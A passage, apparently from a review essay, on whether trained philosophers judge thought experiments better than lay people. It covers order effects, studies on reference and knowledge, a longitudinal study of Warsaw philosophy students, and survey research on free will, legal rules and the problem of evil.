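Buckwalter, in *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, replies that Rini assumes without evidence that the philosophers knew the cases, that they answered from memory, and that memory is immune to order effects. He co-authored one of the studies she criticises, but his examples are good. In one 2012 story, a lazy builder throws bags of concrete off a roof and kills a passer-by. In another, a firefighter can get five children out of a burning orphanage only by smashing a window, which will knock a toddler off a platform to his death. No philosopher could have remembered a verdict on these. Rini had anticipated part of this reply, since she thinks that trained philosophers will recognise the logic of a trolley case however the story is told. But a philosopher can recognise the type of case without having a ready answer, particularly when the details are new.

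Buckwalter also cites the 2015 experiment, in which philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem were no steadier than those who didn't. The philosophers who reported stable opinions are even more relevant to Rini's serious explanation, because their answers also changed with the order. Some philosophers seem to be wrong about how steady their verdicts are. However, the experimenters asked about stability only once, after the participants had answered. Among the philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable view of the Doctrine of Double Effect, 12 of 34 rated the killings equally bad when Switch came first and 19 of 39 did when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for such philosophers are clearer on the disease and nuclear problems, though those problems are further from the questions that divide moral theorists. Rini's two-stage test would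 still be worth running.

### Whether a survey is the right place to look

Kauppinen accepts that the effects occur in surveys but doubts that they carry over to philosophical work. A philosopher normally considers a case to test a particular idea. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for instance, used Switch to question the view that it is always worse to do harm than to allow it. Her readers know what the case is for and compare it with others. A survey participant gets a story with no purpose and nothing at stake, and Kauppinen says he would finish it as quickly as possible. He doubts that anyone can exercise the relevant skill in these conditions, even when told to reflect.

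Kauppinen explains the order effect by arguing that each case makes one moral reason stand out. Push draws attention to the wrong of harming someone against his will, so readers who see it first judge Switch more harshly. Switch draws attention to the number of lives saved, but most people are so sure about Push that this hardly moves them. If he is right, order distorts the weight people give to real reasons, and looking at many cases side by side should correct the balance. This fits the 2015 averages, where judgements of Switch moved far more than judgements of Push. It fits the Six Options result less well, because there the ethicists changed their minds about the simple pushing case. Kauppinen blames the complexity of Six Options, which he thinks nobody can judge by intuition, and says that most ethicists sensibly refuse to try.

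He also thinks that later stages of the work catch many of the remaining errors. Philosophers give less weight to intuitions they hold weakly. Jeff McMahan, for example, said that most people have only doubtful intuitions about his own case of a careful driver who is about to kill a pedestrian by accident, and he declined to rest his theory on it. Philosophers also compare verdicts with principles that are plausible on independent grounds, and colleagues attack any verdict that looks odd. The 2015 experiment gives this some support, because it did not reproduce the effect on principles.

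Being cautious about weak intuitions and checking verdicts with colleagues are good practices, but they protect some verdicts better than others. Caution helps only if philosophers know which of their intuitions are weak, and those who reported stable opinions in the 2015 study seem to have misjudged theirs. Colleagues are good at catching one person's odd verdict but less likely to catch a bias that most of them share. The trolley problem depends on the contrast that diverting the boxcar (Switch) is acceptable and pushing the man (Push) is not, and this contrast changed with order. Among all participants in the 2015 study, 24% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first.

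Kauppinen concedes Rini's point that a philosopher is best placed to judge a case when she understands the theories at stake, which is also when she is most likely to want a particular answer. He doubts that any experiment can test this kind of expertise, and says he believes that McMahan and Frances Kamm have it because he has read many of their books. But he also makes a testable prediction, that order and wording will matter less the more closely a survey resembles real philosophical reflection. To test it, an experimenter could give one group of ethicists a case along with the argument it belongs to, give another group the case alone, and vary the order for both.

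Schwitzgebel and Cushman also expect the effects to stop at some level of expertise. Their results surprised them, and they don't think Thomson would have treated Push and Switch as equivalent in one order and different in the other. Even if they are right about her, only a few specialists would be unaffected, and only on the cases they know best. Most philosophers who rely on a verdict about trolleys have read Thomson, but so, presumably, had many of the 2015 participants, and these philosophers are in no better position to say that order hasn't affected them.

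## Whether philosophers judge differently because of skill

The order and wording of cases sway philosophers about as much as they sway other people, but philosophers' verdicts on the same case still sometimes differ from the public's. A defender of the expertise objection can take these differences as a sign of skill, but philosophers may instead have learned which answer their discipline accepts, or people with unusual intuitions may be more likely to study philosophy.

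### Specialists in language

In *Expertise and Intuitions about Reference*, Machery (2012) tested Devitt's claim that specialists have better intuitions about names than the public. He emailed hundreds of linguists and philosophers of language and used the answers of 272 graduate students and PhD holders whose specialism he could identify. He also asked 26 educated people from outside the field.

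Participants read about Ivy, a pupil in Hong Kong who has heard only one thing about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, that he was the first to work out when the solstices fall. In the story, he stole the discovery from another astronomer. They then said whom Ivy is talking about when she uses the name. Kripke's view implies that she means the thief, and descriptivism implies that she means the real discoverer.

| Specialism | People | Said "the thief" |
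|---|---|---|
| Semantics | 35 | 89% |
| Phonology and phonetics | 32 | 88% |
| Computational linguistics | 28 | 86% |
| Philosophy of language | 31 | 84% |
| None (lay people) | 26 | 77% |
| Psycholinguistics | 48 | 75% |
| Sociolinguistics | 31 | 71% |
| Syntax | 31 | 68% |
| Discourse analysis | 18 | 67% |
| Historical linguistics | 18 | 67% |

Machery found that 86% of the semanticists and philosophers of language, who have probably read Kripke, chose the thief, compared with 69% of the discourse analysts, historical linguists and sociolinguists, whose work makes them attentive to the descriptions that go with a name. Machery argues that if knowing about language made intuitions about names more accurate, it should move all the relevant specialists in the same direction, whichever theory is true. Instead, one kind of training seems to make people more Kripkean and another less so, and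 he concludes that the training biases them.

Machery rejects the possible reply that only semanticists and philosophers of language have the right training. He argues that historical linguists' training is at least as relevant, because they study how a word's reference changes over time. But some of the differences between fields in his table are probably due to chance. Phonologists, who study speech sounds, were as Kripkean as semanticists, and syntacticians were about as descriptivist as historical linguists, though neither phonology nor syntax has much to do with how names refer. The lay people didn't differ significantly from either of his combined groups.

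Machery thinks a larger lay sample would probably have made those differences significant. He adds that a finding of no difference wouldn't help defenders of expertise, since they claim that training improves intuitions. He is right, but his own conclusion also depends on the differences being real.

He also draws on research into grammar, where no one disputes that linguists are trained. Jennifer Culbertson and Steven Gross asked people to judge whether 73 sentences were acceptable, and found that people with extensive knowledge of syntax agreed with one another no more than people who knew only some cognitive science did. A linguist's theory can also influence their judgements. One pair of linguists held that "Why do you think that he left?" has two meanings, a rival group held that it has one, and each side's judgement followed from its own theory.

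### A robot that sees red

Philosophers usually treat seeing red and feeling pain as two examples of conscious experience. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, argued that ordinary people don't group them this way. In one story from their experiment, a simple robot with a video camera picks out a red box. Lay participants tended to say that the robot sees red but to deny, in another story, that it feels pain. Philosophers found it odd to say even that it sees red.

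Philosophers and the public may have differed in skill, in concepts, or only in how they took the question. "Sees red" might mean that Jimmy has a visual experience or just that his camera detects the colour. Sytsma (2018) discusses this kind of worry in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*. If the public meant the camera and philosophers meant the experience, the two groups weren't disagreeing, and philosophers' training had only taught them which sense their colleagues would have in mind. But if the phrase had two distinct senses, we might expect the lay answers to fall into two clusters. They didn't, which is some evidence against this explanation.

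Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that participants said Jimmy "saw" the colour because they had no better way to describe what he did. So they gave participants a list of descriptions that also included "detected green" and "located the green box", and only 28% ticked "Jimmy saw green". But only 57% ticked the same answer for Timmy, an ordinary student who did the same task. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma reasonably takes this as a sign that something in the list was putting people off. When he repeated the study with 90 participants, the figures rose to 42% for Jimmy and 67.5% for Timmy. When he changed the phrase to "saw the blue box", slightly more than half chose it for Jimmy.

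So the public's judgement about the robot depends a good deal on the options. Until we know what that judgement is, we can't tell how much philosophers disagree with it, let alone whether they are right to disagree.

### Judgements about knowledge

In 2020 Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared philosophers with lay people and with academics in other fields. The other academics were a useful comparison because they are as educated as philosophers and also do research. Philosophers distinguished more sharply than the others between some Gettier cases and ordinary justified true belief. The other academics' answers were closer to the public's, and Starmans and Friedman wondered whether philosophers had developed their own concept of knowledge by talking mainly to each other.

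*Not Esoteric, Just Fallible*, a reply to them, concludes instead that philosophers do have expertise, because they understand that nobody can know something false and many other people apparently don't. In the stories in which someone's belief is false, none of the philosophers said that the person has knowledge, but 52% of lay people and 29% of the other academics did. The 29% is high, given that only 39% of those academics granted knowledge even in the plain cases.

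The figures show less than that. Starmans and Friedman point out that people who say someone with a false belief "knows" don't mean it literally, and prefer to say that she only thinks she knows when the survey offers that answer. These people seem to understand that knowledge requires truth, but they need a carefully worded question to show it. Philosophers use "know" strictly without being prompted, which gives them an advantage in a survey that a better questionnaire would remove.

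The reply also concedes that the public may be right about Gettier cases that involve good evidence, like that of Darrel and the lookalike animals. Non-philosophers tend to judge that the character in these cases has knowledge, and more and more philosophers agree with them.

Epistemologists seem to share the public's tendency to grant knowledge in one kind of case where the textbook verdict denies it. In the textbook example, Henry looks at a real barn in a district that, unknown to him, is full of barn fronts with nothing behind them, and the verdict is that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn. In a 2016 study, Horvath and Wiegmann gave epistemologists and lay people stories with the same structure but different details, including one about counterfeit banknotes. Both groups tended to grant knowledge. The epistemologists did better than lay people on another story, in which 3.8% of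 them agreed that a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 33.8% of lay people.

According to Horvath and Wiegmann, defenders of expertise have to show that experts' intuitions differ from the public's, are better, and match the consensus in the discipline. The coin flip supports the first two claims. The barn cases count against the third, and suggest that a consensus can become established in textbooks without matching what specialists would say about a new example.

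Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022), in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, distinguish the usual claim that philosophers are "immune experts" from the claim that they are "informed experts". People with a PhD in philosophy were slightly better than lay people at identifying the information that matters to a verdict, in stories modelled on five famous cases, including Gettier's and the fake barns. This is close to the skill that Williamson attributes to philosophers, but they may have done better because they already knew which details mattered in the original cases.

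A misprint in Horvath and Wiegmann's banknote story accidentally tested such attention. In one place they wrote "dollar bills" instead of "ten dollar bills", which, taken literally, spoils the comparison with the barns. As far as they could tell, none of the participants, conference audiences or native speakers who proofread the story noticed. Readers probably filled in the intended meaning, as people do with misprints.

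### Why comparing groups is not enough

All the studies above compare people at one moment, so they can't show whether studying philosophy changes people's judgements. Basketball players are taller than other people, but basketball doesn't make anyone grow. If philosophers are more likely than historians to deny that Smith knows, studying philosophy may have changed their minds. Or people who already found the verdict obvious may have enrolled in philosophy because the subject made sense to them. Students who kept disagreeing with their teachers may have changed their answers to fit in, or given up and studied something else.

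Matching philosophers and non-philosophers for age and education doesn't rule out selection effects, because people choose their subject partly for reasons that affect their intuitions. To separate training from selection, researchers have to question the same people before, during and after their training, along with a similar group who study something else.

### Seven questionnaires in Warsaw

Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel studied this question at the University of Warsaw, in a study that Daily Nous reported. They recruited philosophy students who started in 2017 and 2018, and used cognitive science students as the control group. The study had 226 participants, 180 of them from the beginning. They answered the same questionnaire at the start of each of their six semesters and again at the start of the following academic year.

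The questionnaire contained ten well-known cases. Several have come up already: a Gettier case about a Buick, the fake barns, the Gödel story, the experience machine, and a version of the teletransporter that goes wrong and makes two copies of the traveller. Another was a story like Knobe's chairman case, in which someone upsets an aunt as a side effect. The other four were as follows.

- **Truetemp:** A man has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he has no idea why he has them. Does he know the temperature?
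- **Twin Earth:** A distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Is XYZ water?
- **Violinist:** You wake up connected to a sick violinist who will die if you unplug yourself. Do you have a duty to stay?
- **Frankfurt:** Frank kills Furt of his own accord, but something would have made him do it anyway. Is he responsible?

Students picked an answer to each case and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two into a score, so that a very confident "yes" when asked whether someone knows counts as +5 and a very confident "no" as −5.

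In the first questionnaire, most students in both groups, like most of the public, denied that the man in the Gettier case knows. The philosophy students then discussed Gettier cases at length in their epistemology course. By the second questionnaire, their average had dropped by 1.63 points, meaning that they denied knowledge more often, more confidently or both. Relative to the cognitive science students, whose answers stayed about the same, the drop was 2.26 points.

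In the fake barn case, both groups at first tended to say that the man knows he is looking at a barn. After one semester, the philosophy students tended to say that he doesn't, and they continued to do so for the rest of the study. The cognitive science students continued to say that he does.

The other cases moved much less, as the table shows.

| Case | When the philosophy students met it in class | What happened to their answers |
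|---|---|---|
| Gettier | First semester, in depth | Large, lasting shift to the textbook verdict |
| Fake barns | First semester, in depth | Large, lasting shift to the textbook verdict |
| Truetemp | Not taught | Very little change |
| Gödel | Second year, then in depth in the third | Shift towards Kripke, before the scheduled classes |
| Twin Earth | Briefly in epistemology, then in the second and third years | Slightly less firm that XYZ isn't water, like the controls |
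| Violinist | Second year | Moved towards a duty to stay, then back |
| Frankfurt | Brief mention in the second year | Firmer that Frank is responsible, but only at the end |
| Upset aunt | Mentioned in an optional third-year course | One shift towards calling the harm intentional |
| Experience machine | Not taught | No change |
| Teletransporter | Second year, with other identity cases | No change |

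Truetemp is the most revealing of these cases because it belongs to epistemology, as the barns do, but as far as the researchers know the course didn't cover it. Between the first and second questionnaires, the cognitive science students moved 1.67 points towards granting knowledge. The philosophy students, after a semester of epistemology, moved about 0.6 points the other way, much less than they moved on Gettier and the barns, the two cases their teachers had explained.

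Some of the smaller movements in the table may be noise. The ten cases had twelve questions in total, because the Frankfurt case had three. Each question allowed six comparisons from one questionnaire to the next, making 72 comparisons for the philosophy students. If nothing had really changed, about three or four of these would still have passed the usual test of significance. The researchers connect the Frankfurt result with the ethics course, but that course had finished some months before the answers changed. They suspect that a logic course introduced the Gödel story early, but had no data to check this. The shifts on Gettier and the barns are less likely to be noise, since both were large, came straight after the teaching and lasted.

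### Whether unusual people choose philosophy

The study also provides some evidence about selection. On two cases the groups already differed in the first semester. The philosophy students were slightly less inclined to say that the man knows he is looking at a barn, and much less firm in denying that the aunt's distress was intentional. The difference about the aunt hardly changed in three years, so the course can't have caused it. Throughout the study, philosophy students were a little less confident than the controls, significantly so on nine of the twelve questions. The researchers suggest that more cautious people may choose philosophy, or that philosophy students take the questions more seriously because the questions are about their own subject.

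To find out whether dissenters leave, the researchers compared the first answers of students who were still taking part at the third questionnaire with those of students who weren't. They found no significant differences. The shifts on the Gettier and barn cases remained when they reran the main analysis with only the students who had completed nearly all the questionnaires. Because these shifts took place within the same people, departures can't explain them.

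The dropout analysis is weaker evidence about where professional philosophers come from. It could easily have missed a modest difference, given a sample this size split roughly in half, and it covers only the first year. People who go on to teach philosophy must also get into graduate school and then find a job, and the people who decide have usually read their essays. If holding the accepted verdicts helps at that stage, an undergraduate study wouldn't detect it.

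### Three ways the skill could work

Maćkiewicz and colleagues used their results to test three accounts of what philosophical training might teach, assuming for the sake of argument that training improves judgements about cases.

On the Method Model, students learn a general skill of judging thought experiments, so their verdicts should improve in every area. On the Subfield Model, they learn a separate skill in each area, so someone who has taken epistemology should judge all cases about knowledge better, including new ones. On the Restricted Expertise Model, each skill covers only one concept or even part of one, so verdicts change piece by piece.

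The Method Model doesn't fit the results, because teaching epistemology didn't change the answers to most of the questionnaire. Truetemp counts against the Subfield Model, and so does the experience machine, since judgements about it didn't change while students were taking ethics. Only the Restricted Expertise Model fits, partly because it predicts so little. The researchers point out that it would fit even if each verdict depended on a separate skill, and being able to give one verdict is hardly a skill. This might bother Egler and Ross less, because they want to assess expertise one method and one puzzle at a time. But a philosopher who relies on the Restricted Expertise Model has to show that her training covers the case she is judging, so she can't dismiss a survey just by saying that she is trained.

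Maćkiewicz and colleagues prefer another explanation. Students have to learn the standard analysis of a famous case to pass the course, and they may simply come to believe it. This would explain why verdicts changed where the teaching was thorough and philosophers agree, and why they didn't change on the teletransporter, where teachers have no agreed answer to pass on. When the researchers asked the lecturers afterwards, the epistemologists all said they had taken care to make sure students understood the Gettier and barn cases. The researchers don't accuse anyone of indoctrination, and they admit that their explanation doesn't account for everything they observed.

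Students may also have understood a reason, which is narrower than a general skill but more than a memorised answer. If a teacher persuades a student that a belief isn't knowledge when it is true by luck, she will change her mind about Gettier cases and probably about the barns, and she will have learned something. She would have no reason to change her mind about Truetemp, because the man's device makes his beliefs reliably true, and the puzzle is whether he also needs some grasp of why they are. So the Truetemp result is strong evidence against a skill that covers all of epistemology, but weak evidence against the idea that the students grasped an argument about luck.

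We could test whether students had learned an answer or understood an argument by giving them a new story about luck that no textbook contains. Someone who had understood the argument would recognise the same problem in a story about counterfeit banknotes, while someone who had only memorised that Henry doesn't know about the barn would treat it as new. The Warsaw students never got such a story, because they saw the same ten cases each time. But Horvath and Wiegmann gave something like it to professional epistemologists, who tended to say that the person in the story did have knowledge. So the Warsaw students seem to have learned a verdict on the barns that people who teach epistemology don't reliably give in a similar case about banknotes. For the barn case at least, a learned answer is the best explanation. The question remains open for Gettier's own case, partly because most students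 gave the same verdict before anyone taught it to them.

Knobe's hypothesis about conflicting intuitions also allows that a philosophy course might teach students which of two intuitions to go with, without changing the intuitions themselves. In a talk that The Experimental Philosophy Blog announced in April 2026, Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen presented two studies of fifteen thought experiments, one using participants' own reports and the other tracking their mouse movements. People felt drawn towards the answer they didn't give, and more so when that answer was a popular one. A student who changes her mind about the barns may likewise still feel drawn towards her old answer.

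### Undergraduates, controls and familiar stories

Several readers of Daily Nous complained that the study tested undergraduates but drew conclusions about professionals. Shanteau would class even graduate students as novices. Another reader, apparently one of the researchers, replied that defenders of expertise, including Williamson, say some of the skill develops early.

The paper adds a better argument. If only a few outstanding philosophers had the skill, that skill couldn't explain why philosophers in general agree about cases. So it must be common among people with an ordinary philosophical education, and we should expect to see signs of it by the end of a degree.

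Even so, the data from Warsaw can't rule out a skill that takes ten years to develop instead of three. The researchers call this idea ad hoc, which is a little harsh, because people in many professions become good only after long practice. But the idea is doubtful, because philosophers get little clear feedback on their verdicts after they graduate, and the order and wording of cases still sway those who have been in the profession for years.

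The control group is also a problem, because cognitive science students at Warsaw take about 150 hours of compulsory philosophy, including a course that covers both the Gödel story and Twin Earth. A small difference between the groups on those two cases is therefore weak evidence about the effect of philosophical training. This matters less for the barn case, where the groups ended up on opposite sides. Both groups also took the same 120-hour logic course, so the comparison can't show whether logic improves judgement in general.

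The students also saw the same stories seven times in three years. Some may have repeated their earlier answers from memory, which would make their verdicts look more stable than they were. Rini's objection to familiar cases also applies here in a new form, because after the first semester the philosophy students were recalling a case from class, while the controls were still working out what to think about the barn case.

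Warsaw's programme may also be unusual. It divides its time among analytic philosophy, continental philosophy and the history of philosophy, and most courses are compulsory. A study at a department that spends more time on thought experiments might get different results. A reader commenting on Daily Nous's *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022) argued that philosophers who specialise in one field are lay people in the others. If that is right, a fair test of expertise would follow specialists through graduate school and ask them about their own field.

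*Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* proposes a shorter experiment, in which academics from other fields would receive philosophical training and then judge Gettier cases. It argues that such people are too critically minded to be indoctrinated, so if they came to agree with philosophers, the philosophers would probably be right. But a historian may defer to an epistemologist about knowledge, as she would to a chemist about salt, without becoming any better at judging cases herself. The experiment would be more informative if the training included arguments for both verdicts, as the proposal allows, and if participants finished by judging stories their teachers had never discussed.

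Hannikainen and Knobe were also collecting new answers from philosophers in the summer of 2026. Bauer (2026), in *Survey*, posted their request for participants on 30 July. The study takes about five minutes and ends by showing participants how philosophers and non-philosophers answered the same questions.

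## Which questions ordinary judgements can answer

Even if philosophers judge cases no better than other people, the public's answers may be no help with some questions. A survey is much more useful for finding out what most people think, or how residents understand a town's rules, than for working out whether mathematics is a priori.

### What most people think about free will

Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if determinism is true. But Robert Kane claims that most of us start out as incompatibilists, and Laura Ekstrom has written that "nearly all of us" do.

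Philosophers use such claims to place the burden of proof, by an argument like this one.

1. A theory that conflicts with what nearly everyone finds obvious has to explain why nearly everyone is mistaken.
2. Nearly everyone finds it obvious that determinism rules out free will.
3. So compatibilists owe us an explanation, and incompatibilists don't.

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, accept something like the first step and test the second. Besides the story of Jill and the necklace, they used two others. In one, 20 years before Jeremy is born, a supercomputer works out from the laws of nature and the state of the world that he will rob a bank. In the other, genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's values. The identical twins Fred and Barney grow up in different families, and when each finds a wallet, Fred keeps it and Barney returns it. The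 participants were students who had never taken a university philosophy course.

| What the character does | Said he or she acted freely | Said he or she was morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | – |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Barney returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

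Nahmias and his co-authors conclude that incompatibilists have the burden of proof, and some of their reasons don't depend on surveys. Incompatibilists claim that free will and determinism can't coexist in any possible world. They also require more for freedom than compatibilists do, since they require decisions that earlier events don't fix. If the public turned out to be incompatibilist, compatibilists could still recommend a less demanding idea of freedom, but it is hard to see why anyone would revise the ordinary idea to make it more demanding. These are reasons to expect a good argument from incompatibilists, but, as Nahmias and his co-authors say, they don't make incompatibilism less likely to be true.

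Incompatibilists such as Kane might cite their students' reactions, as Derk Pereboom does when he says that beginners typically recoil from compatibilism. Nahmias and his co-authors reply that a compatibilist teacher can present the problem so that most students vote for compatibilism, which is one more reason to distrust Jackson's informal fieldwork.

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) found that most people answered no when asked in the abstract whether anyone could be fully responsible in a universe where everything is determined, but most held Bill, a man in that universe, fully responsible for burning his family to death. To check whether the longer story had made people forget that everything was determined, Nichols and Knobe tried a single sentence in which Bill stabs his family, and 50% still said that he could be fully responsible. The answers to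 the abstract question aren't peculiar to American students, since *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono 2024) found that between 63% and 75% of participants in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia gave the same incompatibilist answer.

The largest study, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019), had 5,268 participants in 20 countries, but that total covers two stories. Only 2,381 people read about Bill in a determined universe, and 736 of them (31%) failed a comprehension question. Of the remaining 1,645, 47% said that Bill acted freely. On seven-point scales, they gave him an average of 3.3 for control over the killing, 4.7 for blame and 5.0 for deserved punishment, so on average they thought he had rather little control but still deserved blame.

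The other participants read about Martin, who decides to kill a friend, unaware that scientists would have made him do it if he had decided not to. More than 80% of those who understood this story said he acted freely. People in Europe, the Americas and the Middle East generally thought Martin freer and more blameworthy than Bill, but people in most of the Asian samples saw little difference. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflectiveness were somewhat less likely to say Bill acted freely, in Asia as well as elsewhere.

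So Kane can cite the answers to the abstract question, and his opponents can cite most of the answers about particular people, but neither side can claim that nearly everyone agrees with it. The people who say that Bill is responsible may not be expressing a theory about determinism. *Forget the Folk*, a 2019 paper, reports that people who had just read an argument for determinism tended to say that determinism and free will were compatible, while people who had read an argument for indeterminism tended to say they were not. Both groups may have been trying to hold on to free will and moral responsibility.

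The expertise objection doesn't apply to these surveys when they test a claim about the public. A philosopher could understand freedom perfectly and still be wrong about what people in Hong Kong think of it. But if most participants misunderstood the stories, the surveys don't show what people think about determinism, because the participants weren't thinking about it.

### Whether people need training to understand determinism

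Kiichi Inarimori uses this possibility to defend the expertise objection in *The Expertise Defense and Experimental Philosophy of Free Will*. Inarimori argues that people can't have intuitions about cases they don't understand, that most people without training don't understand determinism, and that philosophers learn to understand it through study. Training therefore helps to produce intuitions, even if philosophers are as easily swayed by order and wording as everyone else. Inarimori compares philosophers with judges. In one study, judges granted fewer paroles the longer it had been since their last meal, but most of us would still trust a judge's decision more than a novice's.

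Psychologists and philosophers have found two common misreadings of determinism. In one, called bypassing, participants think, like some of the Schroers' students, that if determinism were true, people's wishes would have no effect on what they do. But Jill steals the necklace because she decides to, and determinism adds only that earlier events caused her decision. In a 2014 study by Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias, 73% of those asked the abstract question about Universe A gave incompatibilist answers, and 66% endorsed bypassing.

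Other participants assumed that chance still played a part in the story, which researchers call intrusion. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what the supercomputer predicted. The correct answer was zero. Among people who gave that answer about a human character, only 39% gave compatibilist answers about free will. So intrusion may inflate the number of apparent compatibilists, and bypassing may do the same for incompatibilists.

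Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis checked for these errors in more detail in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* and found them even more common. Among participants who read about Universe A, 67% of one group agreed with at least one statement that reintroduced chance, and 98% of another agreed with at least one bypassing statement.

A check that 98% of people fail may itself be faulty. One of the bypassing statements Murray and Nahmias used was that a person in Universe A "has no control over what they do". Many incompatibilist philosophers would accept this, in the sense of "control" that matters for responsibility, without being confused about determinism. Counting agreement as a misunderstanding therefore partly assumes that compatibilism is true. The statement that Bill's wants have no effect on his actions is a much fairer test.

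In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) doubts that even this is a simple misreading. People say that what a person does in a determined universe wouldn't depend on her beliefs and values, but that what a computer does there would depend on its data and code. They think someone there could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist it. Knobe concludes that they hold the extreme view that determinism would rule out human action but leave machines unaffected. If he is right, researchers who rewrite the story until people stop giving these answers are removing the view they set out to study.

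Samuel Murray replied to Knobe that a fair number of participants contradict themselves, agreeing both that a person will act in a certain way "no matter what" and that there was a slight chance he would choose otherwise. Murray thinks these people have no concept of determinism, while Knobe takes the contradictions as a sign of conflicting intuitions. Neither has yet proposed a test that would decide between these explanations.

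Inarimori's strongest point is that an answer given in confusion isn't evidence about determinism. The case for needing philosophers' answers instead is weaker. Inarimori admits that nobody has directly tested whether philosophers pass these checks, though people who write about determinism professionally very probably would. Inarimori also accepts that someone without formal training may understand determinism after a few hours' teaching, and that her intuitions would then be about as reliable as a professional's, just as a school pupil with good instructions can split water into hydrogen and oxygen as well as a chemist can.

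In that case an experimenter needs participants who understand the story, but they need not be professors. When Murray and Nahmias rewrote their stories to make clear that people's wishes still affect what they do, fewer participants endorsed bypassing and more said that people were responsible. A few extra sentences achieved some of what Inarimori attributes to training.

### What a rule forbids

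Legal philosophers disagree about whether breaking a rule means violating its wording, as textualists hold, or its purpose, as purposivists hold. Knobe imagines a town that has had too many loud parties, so it forbids anyone living within 50 feet of another person to make music at home after midnight. One night a woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She has broken the rule as written, but she hasn't disturbed anyone's sleep.

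In 2023 Brian Flanagan and colleagues gave people similar stories about rules against cars in a park, dogs in a restaurant and phones in a classroom. Most answers followed the wording of the rule, but a substantial minority followed its purpose. Legal experts seem to favour the wording even more. In 2022 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues reported that they were more textualist than lay people because they were more inclined to set aside their moral opinion of what the person had done. The same researchers found that two players relied more on the literal meaning when they had to match each other's answers without communicating, since people who disagree about a rule's purpose can usually still agree about what it says.

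This difference between lawyers and the public needn't mean that either group is mistaken. If we want to know what the town's residents would take the rule to forbid, their answers are the best evidence, and a lawyer's training may make her a worse guide. The residents' understanding matters to the law itself, since it would be unfair to punish people who had obeyed the rule as they ordinarily understood it. If we want to know how a court would decide, we should ask the lawyer, who knows the earlier cases and any special definitions in the statute.

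Lawyers also have an advantage that Williamson's comparison between law students and philosophy students leaves out. An appeal court can overrule a judge, and its decision largely settles what the law is, at least until a higher court or the legislature changes it. Epistemologists have no similar authority to correct their judgements about Gettier's case of Smith and the coins.

### When believers may be the experts

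In the philosophy of religion, ordinary people are arguably the experts. Many have prayed, mourned and wondered about heaven since childhood. If long familiarity with a concept makes someone a good judge of it, a churchgoer may understand providence or sin at least as well as a philosopher who knows them mainly from books. Eleonore Stump argues that some suffering can make sense only to a person who has been through it.

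William Rowe's argument against the existence of God is a useful test of which questions ordinary judgements can answer. Rowe described a fawn that dies slowly after a forest fire and argued that an all-powerful, perfectly good God would have prevented such pointless suffering. He thought almost everyone would agree that the fawn's suffering at least seems pointless. In a 2024 study, Blake McAllister, Ian Church and colleagues asked members of the public how far they agreed. On a 15-point scale, men averaged 6.7 and women 7.1, both slightly below the midpoint of 8. More educated people agreed more, people who had hunted or butchered animals agreed less, and adding context to the story changed the answers.

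Rowe was apparently wrong about how the case strikes most people. It is harder to settle whether the suffering is pointless by asking people with relevant experience, because they often have an interest in the answer. Hunters know more than most of us about how animals die, but they have a reason to be comfortable with it. Believers have thought about suffering and providence, but they might have to give up their faith if they agreed that the fawn's suffering was pointless. An atheist philosopher who has defended Rowe's argument in print has the opposite interest. Hitchcock's worry about asking a drug company's executives whether the drug works applies to all three.

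Believers' experience may also concern a different idea of God from the one philosophers discuss. In classical theism, God is the cause of everything's existence at every moment, rather than one agent among others, so he is no more present in one gust of wind than in another. Jonathan Jong argues that the gods in cognitive scientists' accounts of religion are more like very powerful people who act within the world. If many believers think of God in that way, they may be experts on their own faith but have no special insight into the God of classical theism. An atheist will say they are experts only on what believers think, so we can't decide what their expertise covers without taking a view on whether God exists.

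### Questions that use a technical term

Nobody proposes a survey to settle whether mathematics is a priori, which is Fine's example, and Nahmias and colleagues explain why one would be pointless. They say that if philosophers were interested only in a technical concept of free will, ordinary intuitions about it would be irrelevant, just as ordinary intuitions about validity are to logicians and those about infinity are to mathematicians. Ordinary intuitions matter to the free will debate because we want a theory that bears on everyday praise, blame and punishment.

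"A priori" is a philosopher's term. Someone who first met it in a questionnaire would be applying a definition she had just read, so her answer would mostly show how well she had understood it. Empirical research could still bear on questions about what is a priori. For example, if someone claimed that children learn all their arithmetic by counting objects, psychologists could test this by watching children learn, but asking adults for their opinion would tell us very little.

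Many questions combine technical and ordinary terms. A survey about whether free will is compatible with determinism is worth running because free will is an ordinary notion, but participants first have to learn what determinism is, since that notion is technical. The Gödel studies raise a similar problem because reference is also a technical notion. To ask about it, the experimenters had to use the everyday phrase "talking about", which Ludwig thinks is ambiguous.

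### From the concept to the thing

Even if careful surveys showed exactly what people mean by acting freely, Sosa would say that this isn't what philosophers want to know, because philosophers argue about justice, rightness and knowledge themselves, not about our concepts of them. Frank Jackson thinks we can't find out about these things without examining our concepts of them. In *Metaphysics and Conceptual Analysis*, Kriegel (2017) uses Jackson's argument to defend a role for surveys in philosophy.

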